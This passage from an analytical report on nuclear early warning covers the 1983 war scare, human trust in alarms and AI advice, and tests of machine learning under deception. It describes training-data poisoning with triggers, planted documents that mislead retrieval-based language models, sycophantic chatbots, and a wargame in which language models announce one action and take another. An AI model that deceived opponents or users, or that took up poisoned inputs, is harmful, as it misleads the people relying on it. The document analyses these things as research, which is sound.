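Some of what alarmed the Soviet Union was real. Fischer's 1997 study for the CIA, *A Cold War Conundrum*, describes American aircraft that flew towards Soviet airspace in the early 1980s and turned away at the last moment. In April 1983 US Navy aircraft flew over Zeleny, a Soviet-held island in the Kurils. The advisory board learned that American commanders had wide freedom in how they exercised their forces, and that some used it more aggressively than others. American officials told the board they could not match their own side's secret activity with the Soviet moves that might have been responses to it.

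NATO held Able Archer 83, its yearly exercise in the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, from 7 to 11 November 1983. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually answered with nuclear strikes. The exercise tested a new format for release messages and included messages that moved imaginary forces through every stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had begun at general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. During the wider series of manoeuvres that autumn, the United States flew 16,000 troops to Europe under radio silence. The Wilson Center's *Crying Wolf?* adds that participants several times mistakenly called B-52 bomber flights "strikes", which an eavesdropper could have misunderstood.

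Soviet officers had a particular reason for suspicion because their own exercises portrayed NATO launching a surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre. The Soviet side flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier Able Archers. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Some air units stopped all flights except reconnaissance from 4 to 10 November, probably to have as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. The alert was over by 11 November.

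### How close the scare came to war

An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent conflict and that their warnings of war were propaganda. The advisory board disagreed, believing that key Soviet leaders truly feared a surprise attack and that American actions in 1983 might have inadvertently put relations between the two countries "on a hair trigger". The National Security Archive, which spent twelve years trying to get the board's report released, considers the report the strongest evidence so far that the danger was real.

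The best argument that Soviet fear was real is that Soviet commanders tried to hide many of their preparations from American intelligence. They would have had no reason to hide them if the government had only wanted to frighten Western voters. The secret speeches of KGB chiefs also matched the public warnings.

*The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) makes the main case against a near miss. Miles argues that RYaN was still a research and development project in November 1983 and that its supposed link with Able Archer rests on Gordievsky's testimony. Gordievsky remembered urgent telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but nobody has published their text. Russian memoirs of the period do not mention the exercise and treat the shooting down of the South Korean airliner that September as the dangerous moment. In July 1981, Yuri Andropov, who launched the search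 as head of the KGB and led the Soviet Union from November 1982, privately told the East German security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. Schaefer and colleagues quote the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, telling the Politburo in May 1983 that Washington would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason.

Miles probably goes too far in treating RYaN as a mere project. By November 1983, KGB stations had been sending reports for months, even though the division meant to assess them did not exist until July 1984. He also says the Soviet alert began and ended before the exercise, which conflicts with the board's dates for the halt in flying. But his central objection is sound. The board itself found the depth of Soviet concern "difficult to gauge", and American intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war.

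Soviet leaders could fear an eventual American attack without believing that one was coming that week. There is good evidence of the general fear, but poor evidence that anyone in Moscow came close to ordering a strike. The week was still dangerous, because another mistake could have convinced Soviet leaders that an attack was imminent. Petrov's false alarm had occurred only six weeks earlier. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness. If his commanders had raised it, Soviet officers would have had a genuine indicator to report. The board thought he and his colleagues had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance".

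The board mainly criticized the 1984 estimate for giving a single confident answer. It wanted analysts to set out each explanation, with its probability and the harm of wrongly rejecting it. The threshold rule for warning follows the same reasoning. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation, real Soviet fear deserved more weight than its probability alone justified, because provoking a frightened opponent could start a war.

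### Whether the model changed any decision

RYaN changed what spies did. The KGB set aside 300 posts for it, and by 1984 Soviet ambassadors had orders not to obstruct the officers collecting for it. Its effect on military decisions is much less clear. The advisory board found no link between the computer model and any operational plan, and no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its scores. The released text includes a claim, with the source removed, that the Soviet Union would attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Two other passages in the report lend this claim some support. In its summary, the board describes the model as a way to warn that Soviet strength had fallen far enough to justify striking first. The board also cites a report that many Soviet officials discussed a desperate first strike while Andropov was in power. But neither passage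 shows that the leaders had agreed to attack at a particular score. The Soviet economy weakened further after 1984 and the state collapsed in 1991, so its true relative power must have fallen well below the 1984 level, but no attack followed.

Soviet forces did become readier to fight, but some of those changes came before the worldwide search for indicators. The navy, for example, began shortening the launch times of its missile submarines in 1980. The same fear probably led to both the search and the higher readiness. Soviet engineers also built a partly automatic system for retaliation, known as Dead Hand, which relied on signs of actual nuclear explosions rather than on indicators like RYaN's. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it checked for radiation, ground shock and air pressure, then passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker if it could not reach the leadership.

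RYaN reporting continued after the fear of an attack had faded. In January 1985 a visitor from the London station tried to discuss RYaN with a senior colleague in Moscow, who replied with a swear word, but the monthly reports went on until at least April 1989. One of them covered Able Archer 87 and calmly described NATO's change from peace to war as simulated. By then the people interpreting the indicators expected peace, even though NATO was still practising for nuclear war.

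Ronald Reagan was perhaps the leader whose thinking was most clearly affected. According to the National Security Archive, he considered the "rather stunning array of indicators" of Soviet alarm, wondered whether the Soviets were really scared of the United States, and wanted to meet them face to face to find out.

### What a learned model would share with RYaN

Soviet experts chose RYaN's weights, whereas a modern learned model would estimate its weights from data. But no country has ever suffered a surprise nuclear missile attack, so designers would have to train the model on something else, such as conventional invasions or analysts' past judgments. The KGB used the Second World War as its substitute. A model trained on the judgments of frightened analysts would learn to predict their fear rather than an actual attack.

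The same feedback would also affect a model's scores. If a country's score rises and officials respond by pointing more satellites and analysts at it, they will find more activity there, and the score may rise again. To correct for this, they would need to record what prompted each report and where the information first appeared, count the searches that found nothing, and keep watching some places chosen at random. Soviet analysts would have read the blood-donor report very differently if they had also had a list of every blood drive in Britain over the previous five years.

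Other causes of RYaN's failure were more specific to the Soviet Union. Andropov ordered the search and then, as the country's leader, received its results, so his subordinates had little to gain by telling him it was pointless. A few old and often sick men made the decisions in secret. Most of them had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that this made a numerical score more persuasive to them. A government with a free press and independent reviewers has more chances to find such a mistake, although the American estimate of 1984 was also overconfident and the board corrected it only six years later. Career incentives don't affect software, but if officials train it by approving the reports they find most interesting, as Moscow did with the reports on blood donors, it will learn to send more of them.

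## Experiments on how people respond to alarms and lies

Experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms in a way that battle records cannot, because researchers choose how many alarms are false and compare groups doing the same task. However, the participants are usually students or online volunteers, and no lives depend on their decisions.

### The cry-wolf effect

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied false alarms by threatening people with electric shocks. *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, by Hess and Breznitz, describes an early version of the method. The researchers recorded the heart rates of 96 people as they waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. In the experiments behind *Cry Wolf* (1984), Breznitz cancelled the shock and later threatened the same people again. They showed less fear the second time, which he called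 the false alarm effect. He also varied the probability of the threat and the time people had to protect themselves, and tried to restore their trust by explaining why an alarm had been false.

Less fear does not necessarily mean less action, because an officer can feel calm and still follow the procedure. Bliss (1993) measured action in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* by giving 138 students a task and interrupting it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. When 25 per cent of the alarms were true, for example, these students responded to roughly a quarter of all alarms.

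Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell a true alarm from a false one. If 75 per cent of alarms are true, a person who answers all of them is right 75 per cent of the time, while a person who matches, answering 75 per cent of them, is right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If 25 per cent are true, matching leaves three-quarters of the real emergencies unanswered. Under the threshold rule, such a person should answer either every alarm or none, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. At 25 per cent, answering every alarm is right if ignoring an emergency does more than three times as much harm as responding to a false alarm.

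In one series of laboratory experiments, at most half the alarms were true, and most participants left many of them unanswered. Participants ignored far fewer alarms once they could look at the data behind each one, even when checking took effort.

Tornado warnings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported in 2009 that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths from a tornado by 12 to 29 per cent. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) also concludes that frequent false alarms make warnings less effective over time. The false alarms were not random, so areas with more of them may differ in other ways. Still, these people had their lives at stake, and the effect is in the same direction as in the laboratory.

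### Ignoring alarms and trusting silence

Researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on with other work while it is silent. Operators may stop complying after hearing many false alarms, and if the system has missed several real events, they may stop relying on it and start watching the raw data.

In 2007 Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested whether these two habits are independent. Students performed a tracking task while an automated aid watched for system failures. When the aid tended to miss failures, the students relied on it less. When it tended to give false alarms, they complied less with its alarms and also relied on it less, and their overall performance suffered more. One likely reason is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, which people discover only if they are already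 looking.

Wickens and Dixon also pooled the results of 20 studies to find out how reliable an aid must be to help. People did worse with the aid than without it when its reliability was below about 70 per cent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit traffic displays, puts the threshold at about 75 per cent and warns that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid when they would do better to ignore it.

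This threshold is of little use for missile warning because the events in these experiments were common. The single missile sensor in the earlier hypothetical example is far more than 75 per cent reliable, yet nearly all its alarms are false, so a crew that learned only from experience would have good reason to ignore it.

People can also make too little use of a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had an aid with a d′ of 3, which would be right about 93 per cent of the time with a threshold midway between the two averages. The aid also gave an estimate of its certainty. Participants still used its advice so inefficiently that they gained much less from it than pairs of people gained from working together.

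### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine.

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied both kinds of error in flight simulators in the 1990s. In an experiment published in 1998, 25 professional pilots missed about 55 per cent of the problems that the automation failed to report. When a false message warned of an engine fire, nearly all of them shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there. In a command post, a false memory like this could make one bad report seem corroborated.

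Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick then gave 80 students a simpler flight task in 1999. All the students had gauges that never failed, and half also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid responded to 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the gauges. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted those instructions. In a later experiment by the same group, two-person crews were as prone to these errors as people working alone.

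The students in the alarm experiments used the raw data when they could, while those in the flight task often neglected it. Distrust probably explains the difference, since someone who doubts an alarm has a reason to check the data, while someone who trusts an aid may not check, particularly when it gives no alert.

A long record of steady performance encourages this neglect. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. A later review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera also found more automation bias when an aid was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

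Designers of warning systems therefore face a tradeoff between two errors. Operators learn to dismiss a system that often gives false alarms, but they also stop checking one that has been reliable for years. A stricter filter would make them less likely to dismiss alarms but more likely to trust them unchecked, because the rare alarm that passed the filter would seem more convincing. In 1979 and 1980, American officers reviewed dozens of possible threats a year and rejected nearly all of them, which kept them in practice at checking alarms.

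An opponent can exploit either habit. He can cause false alarms before a real attack, or leave the system alone for years so that its operators will believe a faked alarm.

### Advice from an artificial intelligence

The cockpit experiments used simple automation and small samples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, and the participant could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training, and randomized whether the advice was correct.

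People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch answers after the AI's advice. After controlling for other factors, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that this group switched 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They think people with a little knowledge of AI become overconfident about it, while those with more know its limits. People who did well on the practice questions also switched less often after AI advice, 18 per cent of the time if they got every question right and over 25 per cent if they got none right.

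The upper end of this curve is uncertain because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested system, so switching is not necessarily a sign of bias.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under from the earlier sample who had attended university. When the AI was wrong about one of the easier pictures, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 per cent of the time and the civilians 18 per cent. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one in training (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), whereas the civilians switched almost equally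 often for both.

The cadets recognised aircraft better, getting 77 per cent correct during practice against 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the comparison cannot show that military training caused it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. A clearer case of dangerous distrust occurred in 1988, when the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as a correct identification by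 their combat system.

### Chatbots and unearned confidence

Unlike an engine-fire light, a chatbot can explain a wrong answer fluently. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes three experiments at the Wharton School, with a total of 1,372 participants, that tested how such answers affect people. Participants answered seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer, and most could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation in both cases.

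| Correct answers | Without AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, participants consulted the chatbot on about half the puzzles, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it about 80 per cent of the time. This figure exaggerates the harm, because many people would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. The fall in correct answers from 46 to 32 per cent is a better measure. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

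Shaw and Nave call this behaviour, adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, "cognitive surrender". Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* reported that people in the study relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The experiments did not show that, and their higher confidence suggests that most participants did not know. The analyst whose chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 may have surrendered in this way, but the public accounts do not establish how carefully the analyst checked the answer.

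In the second experiment, a limit of thirty seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy with or without AI. Of the people who consulted the chatbot and received a wrong answer, 6 per cent rejected it and found the right one, about 12 percentage points fewer than without the limit. In the third experiment, a bonus of 20 cents per correct answer, a lottery ticket and immediate feedback raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20 to 42 per cent. Missile-warning crews can get such feedback in exercises but not from real attacks.

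A chatbot can also mislead people without telling them anything false. Batista and Griffiths tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), using a number-sequence puzzle with 557 online participants. The participants saw 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers were even. Many people guess a narrower rule, such as numbers that rise by two. After each guess, a chatbot gave them another sequence that fitted the true rule.

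| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm every guess. The researchers had not planned to compare the ordinary chatbot with random sequences, and more people dropped out of the random group, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

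Batista and Griffiths explain the result with Bayes' theorem. Evidence helps if it comes from the true state of the world, but a flattering chatbot draws its evidence from the user's hypothesis. Suppose 100 analysts each think there is a 30 per cent chance that troops at the border will invade and a 70 per cent chance that they are on exercise. Thirty ask a chatbot about an invasion and 70 ask about an exercise. Nine in ten replies support the hypothesis the analyst asked about, and the analysts treat each reply as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Those who asked about an invasion now put its probability at 72 per cent on average, and the others put it at 12 per cent. The average over all 100 is still 30 per cent, whatever the troops intend to do. KGB officers produced the same kind of evidence when they searched for the blood drives that Moscow had asked about.

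The puzzle took about five minutes and paid $1.10, so it cannot show how an analyst would treat a belief held for years. There is even less evidence on lasting effects. In CTC Sentinel (2025), the retired army intelligence officer Nicholas Clark warns that chatbots may stunt analysts' development. He cites an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed the least brain activity and increasingly copied its text. Copying suggests low effort, but the experiment did not test whether anyone became worse at judging evidence.

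### Detecting lies and weighing hypotheses

People are poor at recognising lies from how someone speaks or behaves. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 papers and reports covering 24,483 judges. On average, the judges classified 54 per cent of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50 per cent. They recognised 47 per cent of lies but also called 39 per cent of true statements lies, so their judgement that a statement was a lie had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 (47/39). Police officers and other professionals did about as well as students.

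Most of these judges watched strangers and could not check the facts. When J. Pete Blair, Timothy Levine and Allison Shaw gave people relevant background facts in 2010, accuracy rose to about 75 per cent. A warning analyst usually has such facts, and may never see the person who wrote a report. The 54 per cent figure therefore applies best to meetings with ambassadors and interviews with defectors, and is a reason to give little weight to how sincere they seem.

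Suspicion is also a weak defence against deception. *Psychological Vulnerabilities to Deception, for Use in Computer Security* (Yuill, Denning and Feer, 2007) reviews evidence that people who expect deception start to see it where there is none. During the Second World War, for example, German officers obtained several genuine Allied plans and dismissed them as tricks. The review also describes how people, including research psychologists, read too much into small samples. A deceiver may therefore need to repeat a harmless action only a few times to condition his victim.

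Intelligence services have tried to improve judgment with structured methods. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. An analyst lists every plausible explanation, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and then favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

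Tests of the method have been disappointing. In a 2008 experiment with 24 people, Paul Lehner and colleagues found that it reduced bias towards a favoured hypothesis only among those without experience in intelligence analysis. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel later assigned 50 intelligence analysts at random either to be trained in the method and use it or to work as they liked. The trained group did not follow all the steps, and the method may have made their judgments less consistent. In a related analysis, the untrained group's probability estimates were slightly more accurate.

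Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 per cent. However, none of the evidence in these tests was deceptive. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between analysts, but it would not remove the error caused by a planted report that pushed all their estimates in the same direction.

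### From the laboratory to a missile-warning crew

Being a professional does not by itself prevent these errors. The pilots in the simulator shut down healthy engines, and police officers detected lies no better than students did. The cadets' results are more encouraging, but the cadets were looking at pictures in an online survey, with no commander waiting for an answer.

Higher stakes could make people more or less likely to catch wrong advice. Small payments and feedback made people check chatbots more carefully, and an officer who might start a nuclear war has a far stronger motive. But he also has very little time, and the thirty-second limit made wrong advice harder to correct. Nobody can ethically recreate the fear of a nuclear attack to find out which effect is stronger.

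The greatest difference is how often the event occurs. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search images for a target, much as airport staff search luggage. The searchers missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Missile-warning crews have never faced a real nuclear attack. Every alarm they have experienced was an exercise, a fault or a harmless launch, so they would probably be strongly inclined to disbelieve the next one.

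In 1983 Petrov showed this kind of disbelief towards a satellite system he considered new and unreliable. An officer who had worked for twenty years with software that never gave a serious false alarm would have less reason to doubt it, especially in a crisis. The experiments make both reactions plausible, but none can predict how often a real crew would make either mistake.

Exercises are the only way to give a crew frequent practice with attacks. They are a limited substitute for real attacks, because crews who know that a report is part of an exercise do not have to decide whether it is real.

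## Tests of how machines respond to deception

A machine-learning model learns by finding patterns in large numbers of labelled examples. No such examples exist of a real nuclear missile attack, so the designers of an early-warning model have to train and test it on substitutes.

### Learning without examples

The shortage of data is worse for some tasks than others. Countries launch rockets and test missiles often, so designers have plenty of data on what a launch looks like to a satellite. They have none on a nuclear attack or the weeks of preparation before it. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, trust predictions based on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, more than predictions of what people will decide. Even weather forecasters, who have physical laws and vast numbers of measurements, can predict the weather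 reliably only about a week ahead.

Models also tend to fail when conditions differ from those in their training data. In 2020, models that had predicted shopping and traffic well became inaccurate because the pandemic changed people's habits. An enemy who wants surprise has good reason to depart from his past behaviour deliberately.

Engineers can measure false alarms in peacetime, though slowly. Even if a system runs for ten years without one, the true rate could be as high as about one every three years (at the 95 per cent confidence level, assuming false alarms occur at random and at a constant rate). Engineers would also learn nothing from those ten years about how often the system would miss an attack.

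Designers can simulate attacks, but a simulation contains only the kinds of attack they have thought of. If every simulated attack involved hundreds of missiles, a model might learn Petrov's rule that five missiles are never an attack.

Military researchers face a milder version of this problem when they train software to recognise vehicles. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes the available datasets as small and sensitive, with little public material on rare events. Civilian pictures are an imperfect substitute because models trained on them may do poorly on military vehicles, according to *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026).

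In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI-edited training pictures help a detector recognise camouflaged vehicles. They trained the detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles and scored it out of 100 for finding, outlining and naming them. It scored 86.6 on ordinary photographs but only 56.8 on vehicles hidden by foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers, which block several kinds of sensor. Adding training pictures on which an image generator had painted camouflage raised the score on hidden vehicles to 69.9. Adding pictures with plain black bars drawn across the vehicles raised it from 56.8 to 62.6, so a large part of the gain came from showing the detector partly hidden vehicles.

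The artificial pictures could also make detection worse. Multi-spectral covers are rare in public photographs, and neither of the two generators drew them convincingly. Detectors trained on those pictures scored 66.5 and 70.9 on real covers, while one trained without them scored 75.4. Scores varied by several points between training runs, so these differences are uncertain. After the researchers tuned one generator on 14 real examples and used more of its pictures, the score rose to 79.8. People who simulate a nuclear attack have fewer real examples than that to correct their simulations.

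### Altered images and poisoned training data

Camouflage hides a vehicle from both people and machines, but classifiers can also fail because of small changes to an image that a person might not notice. Brignac, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026), using 500 radar images of ten types of ground vehicle. Their classifier correctly identified 90 per cent of the unaltered images, but its accuracy fell to between 59 per cent and zero under four known kinds of attack at various strengths.

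Changes to the image data itself produced the lowest accuracy. Changes modelled on physical radar reflections left accuracy at 28 per cent or more. The strengths of the two kinds of change are hard to compare, but the difference suggests that deceiving the system is harder for someone who can only alter the reflections reaching the radar than for an intruder who can alter the data afterwards.

The researchers' defence was software that generated ten views of the same vehicle from other angles, classified each view and took a majority vote. Accuracy was then about 95 per cent on unaltered images and about 86 to 96 per cent on altered ones. An older defence, which adds random noise to the image before voting, did much worse. Light noise gave no protection against the strongest attacks, and heavier noise cut accuracy on unaltered images to below 30 per cent. The new defence's results are encouraging,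 but all four attacks are older than it, and an attacker who knew how it worked might be able to beat it. Engineers can also include altered images in the training data. *ARMOR* (2026) describes this as particularly effective, although it often requires a larger network that needs more computing power.

An opponent may also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. In data poisoning, the opponent plants misleading examples in the training data, sometimes with a visual trigger that will cause mistakes later. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, point out that military developers increasingly start from public datasets and ready-trained models, which gives opponents an opportunity to tamper with them. They tested how well poisoning would work on a small set of images of military and civilian vehicles.

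With 20 per cent of the training images poisoned, the trigger worked at most 10 per cent of the time. With 30 per cent poisoned, it worked up to 39 per cent of the time on the newer of two detectors. But that detector's score on clean images fell from 95 to 80, which its owner would probably notice. It also often misclassified vehicles in pictures without the trigger, so the false labels, rather than the trigger, may have caused many of the errors. The experiment shows that poisoning is possible, but it is poor evidence that an opponent could do it secretly.

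Liezenga and colleagues also built a tool to screen training images. Given one poisoned and one clean image from the military collection, it would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious 94 per cent of the time. If its scores follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, a threshold midway between the average scores for poisoned and clean images would catch 87 per cent of the poisoned images and wrongly flag 13 per cent of the clean ones. If one image in every hundred were poisoned, about 94 per cent of the flagged images would be clean, and somebody would have to check every flagged image.

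| Test | Normal result | Under deception | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged vehicles (Stein and colleagues) | 86.6 out of 100 | 56.8 | 69.9 |
| Altered radar images (Brignac and colleagues) | 90% correct | 0–59% correct | About 86–96% correct |
| 30% of training images poisoned, newer detector, strongest result (Liezenga and colleagues) | 94.9 out of 100 | 79.9 on clean images; trigger works 39% of the time | Screening tested separately |

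All these tests involve vehicles on the ground. Governments have good reason to keep secret any tests of missile-warning sensors against decoys, so the published figures cannot give an error rate for a real warning system.

### False documents and conflicting sources

Strategic warning depends heavily on written reports, which language models can read far faster than people. By 2024, thousands of American intelligence analysts were using a CIA chatbot called Osiris to summarise public and commercial sources, according to *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (Bajak, 2024). Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, has compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing pieces and adding others from a different puzzle.

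In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues tested whether planted documents could mislead language models that search a large collection of texts before answering. Five false texts per question, in a collection of millions, were enough to make a model give the planted answer about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers wrote the false texts for questions they already knew, but an enemy can easily guess that analysts will ask whether he is about to attack.

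*ClashEval* (Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, 2024) tested language models with documents that contradicted what they already knew. When a model would have answered correctly without the document, it adopted the document's false answer more than 60 per cent of the time. Models did this less often when the false answer was far from the truth. A planted report that changes the expected date of an attack by two weeks may therefore be more dangerous than one that makes a wildly false claim.

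Both experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But greater intelligence does not fully solve the problem, because if a planted document is plausible and the model has no other source, accepting it may be the correct inference from the evidence. A model also needs to know where each report originated, just as the KGB's readers needed to.

Generative AI also makes false evidence easier to produce. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) reports that fabricated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, along with fake satellite images of destroyed airfields. The paper relies on a secondary account and gives no evidence that the fakes changed an official decision.

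### Forecasting and the Rhombus claim

Researchers can test forecasting more fairly than most analytical skills, because a model's training data cannot include events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, an ongoing test by Ezra Karger and colleagues, compares language models with people on questions about future events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the best human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the organisers projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026.

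Few of the people involved in such events are trying to mislead a forecaster, so even a model that forecasts as well as the best humans might do worse at predicting a surprise attack. But a model with a good Brier score has at least learned not to predict disaster too often.

Bajak reports that Rhombus Power, a Silicon Valley company, used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80 per cent certainty, for an American government client. The company's software draws on more than 5,000 streams of public data in 250 languages. That timing would date the forecast to late October 2021, roughly a month before the sustained American and British warnings began. If the company made the forecast as described, it deserves some credit.

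One correct forecast is still weak evidence of skill, because a company that gave every tense border an 80 per cent chance of invasion would have predicted this one too. Suppose a system monitors 50 borders and, for each one, wrongly forecasts an invasion in 1 per cent of peaceful months. It will give about six false warnings a year. If it also predicts one real invasion that year, only about one warning in seven will be right.

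To judge Rhombus, an outsider would need every forecast it made, including those where nothing happened. Each forecast would need a date, a probability, a deadline and a definition of the event, since a "full-scale invasion" is much harder to predict than "some Russian attack". The forecasts from spring 2021 would be especially useful to check, because Russia massed troops near Ukraine and then withdrew many of them without invading. If Rhombus was 80 per cent sure in April as well as in October, its October forecast would be much less impressive.

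Scoring would then be simple. If Rhombus had given each of ten possible invasions an 80 per cent chance and only one had happened, its Brier score would be 0.58, far worse than the 0.09 it would have received by saying 10 per cent each time. Even twenty independent forecasts of 80 per cent would be a useful test. If the probabilities were accurate, about sixteen should come true. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time would get sixteen or more right less than 1 per cent of the time.

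Invasions are too rare to build such a record quickly. But Rhombus says it also warns customers of imminent North Korean missile launches and Chinese space operations, which happen often enough to score. A good record on these would show that the software can recognise preparations, but not that it could do so when an enemy was working hard to disguise preparations for war.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

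Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how language models predict an opponent who can lie to them. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, so neither saw the other's latest announcement before choosing. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each had a hidden value between −95 and 1,000.

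| Model | Average forecast error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

The last column matters most for warning because it counts the times an opponent's escalation badly surprised a model. Some of these surprises resembled conditioning. In one game with a fixed deadline, GPT-5.2 spent five turns doing exactly what it announced and kept to conventional warfare. Claude predicted more of the same, but GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on the final turn.

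Payne argues that models often noticed a danger without allowing for it in their forecasts. In the main example, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, then predicted only a nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, but a random accident, which the game's rules allowed, turned it into all-out nuclear war. The example is therefore weaker evidence for Payne's argument than it looks.

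Payne also suggests that in another game GPT-5.2 exploited a reputation for restraint before striking. On the decisive turn, however, GPT-5.2 announced the same level of attack that it chose, and Gemini could not yet see the announcement. Gemini's surprise therefore does not show that GPT-5.2 meant to deceive it.

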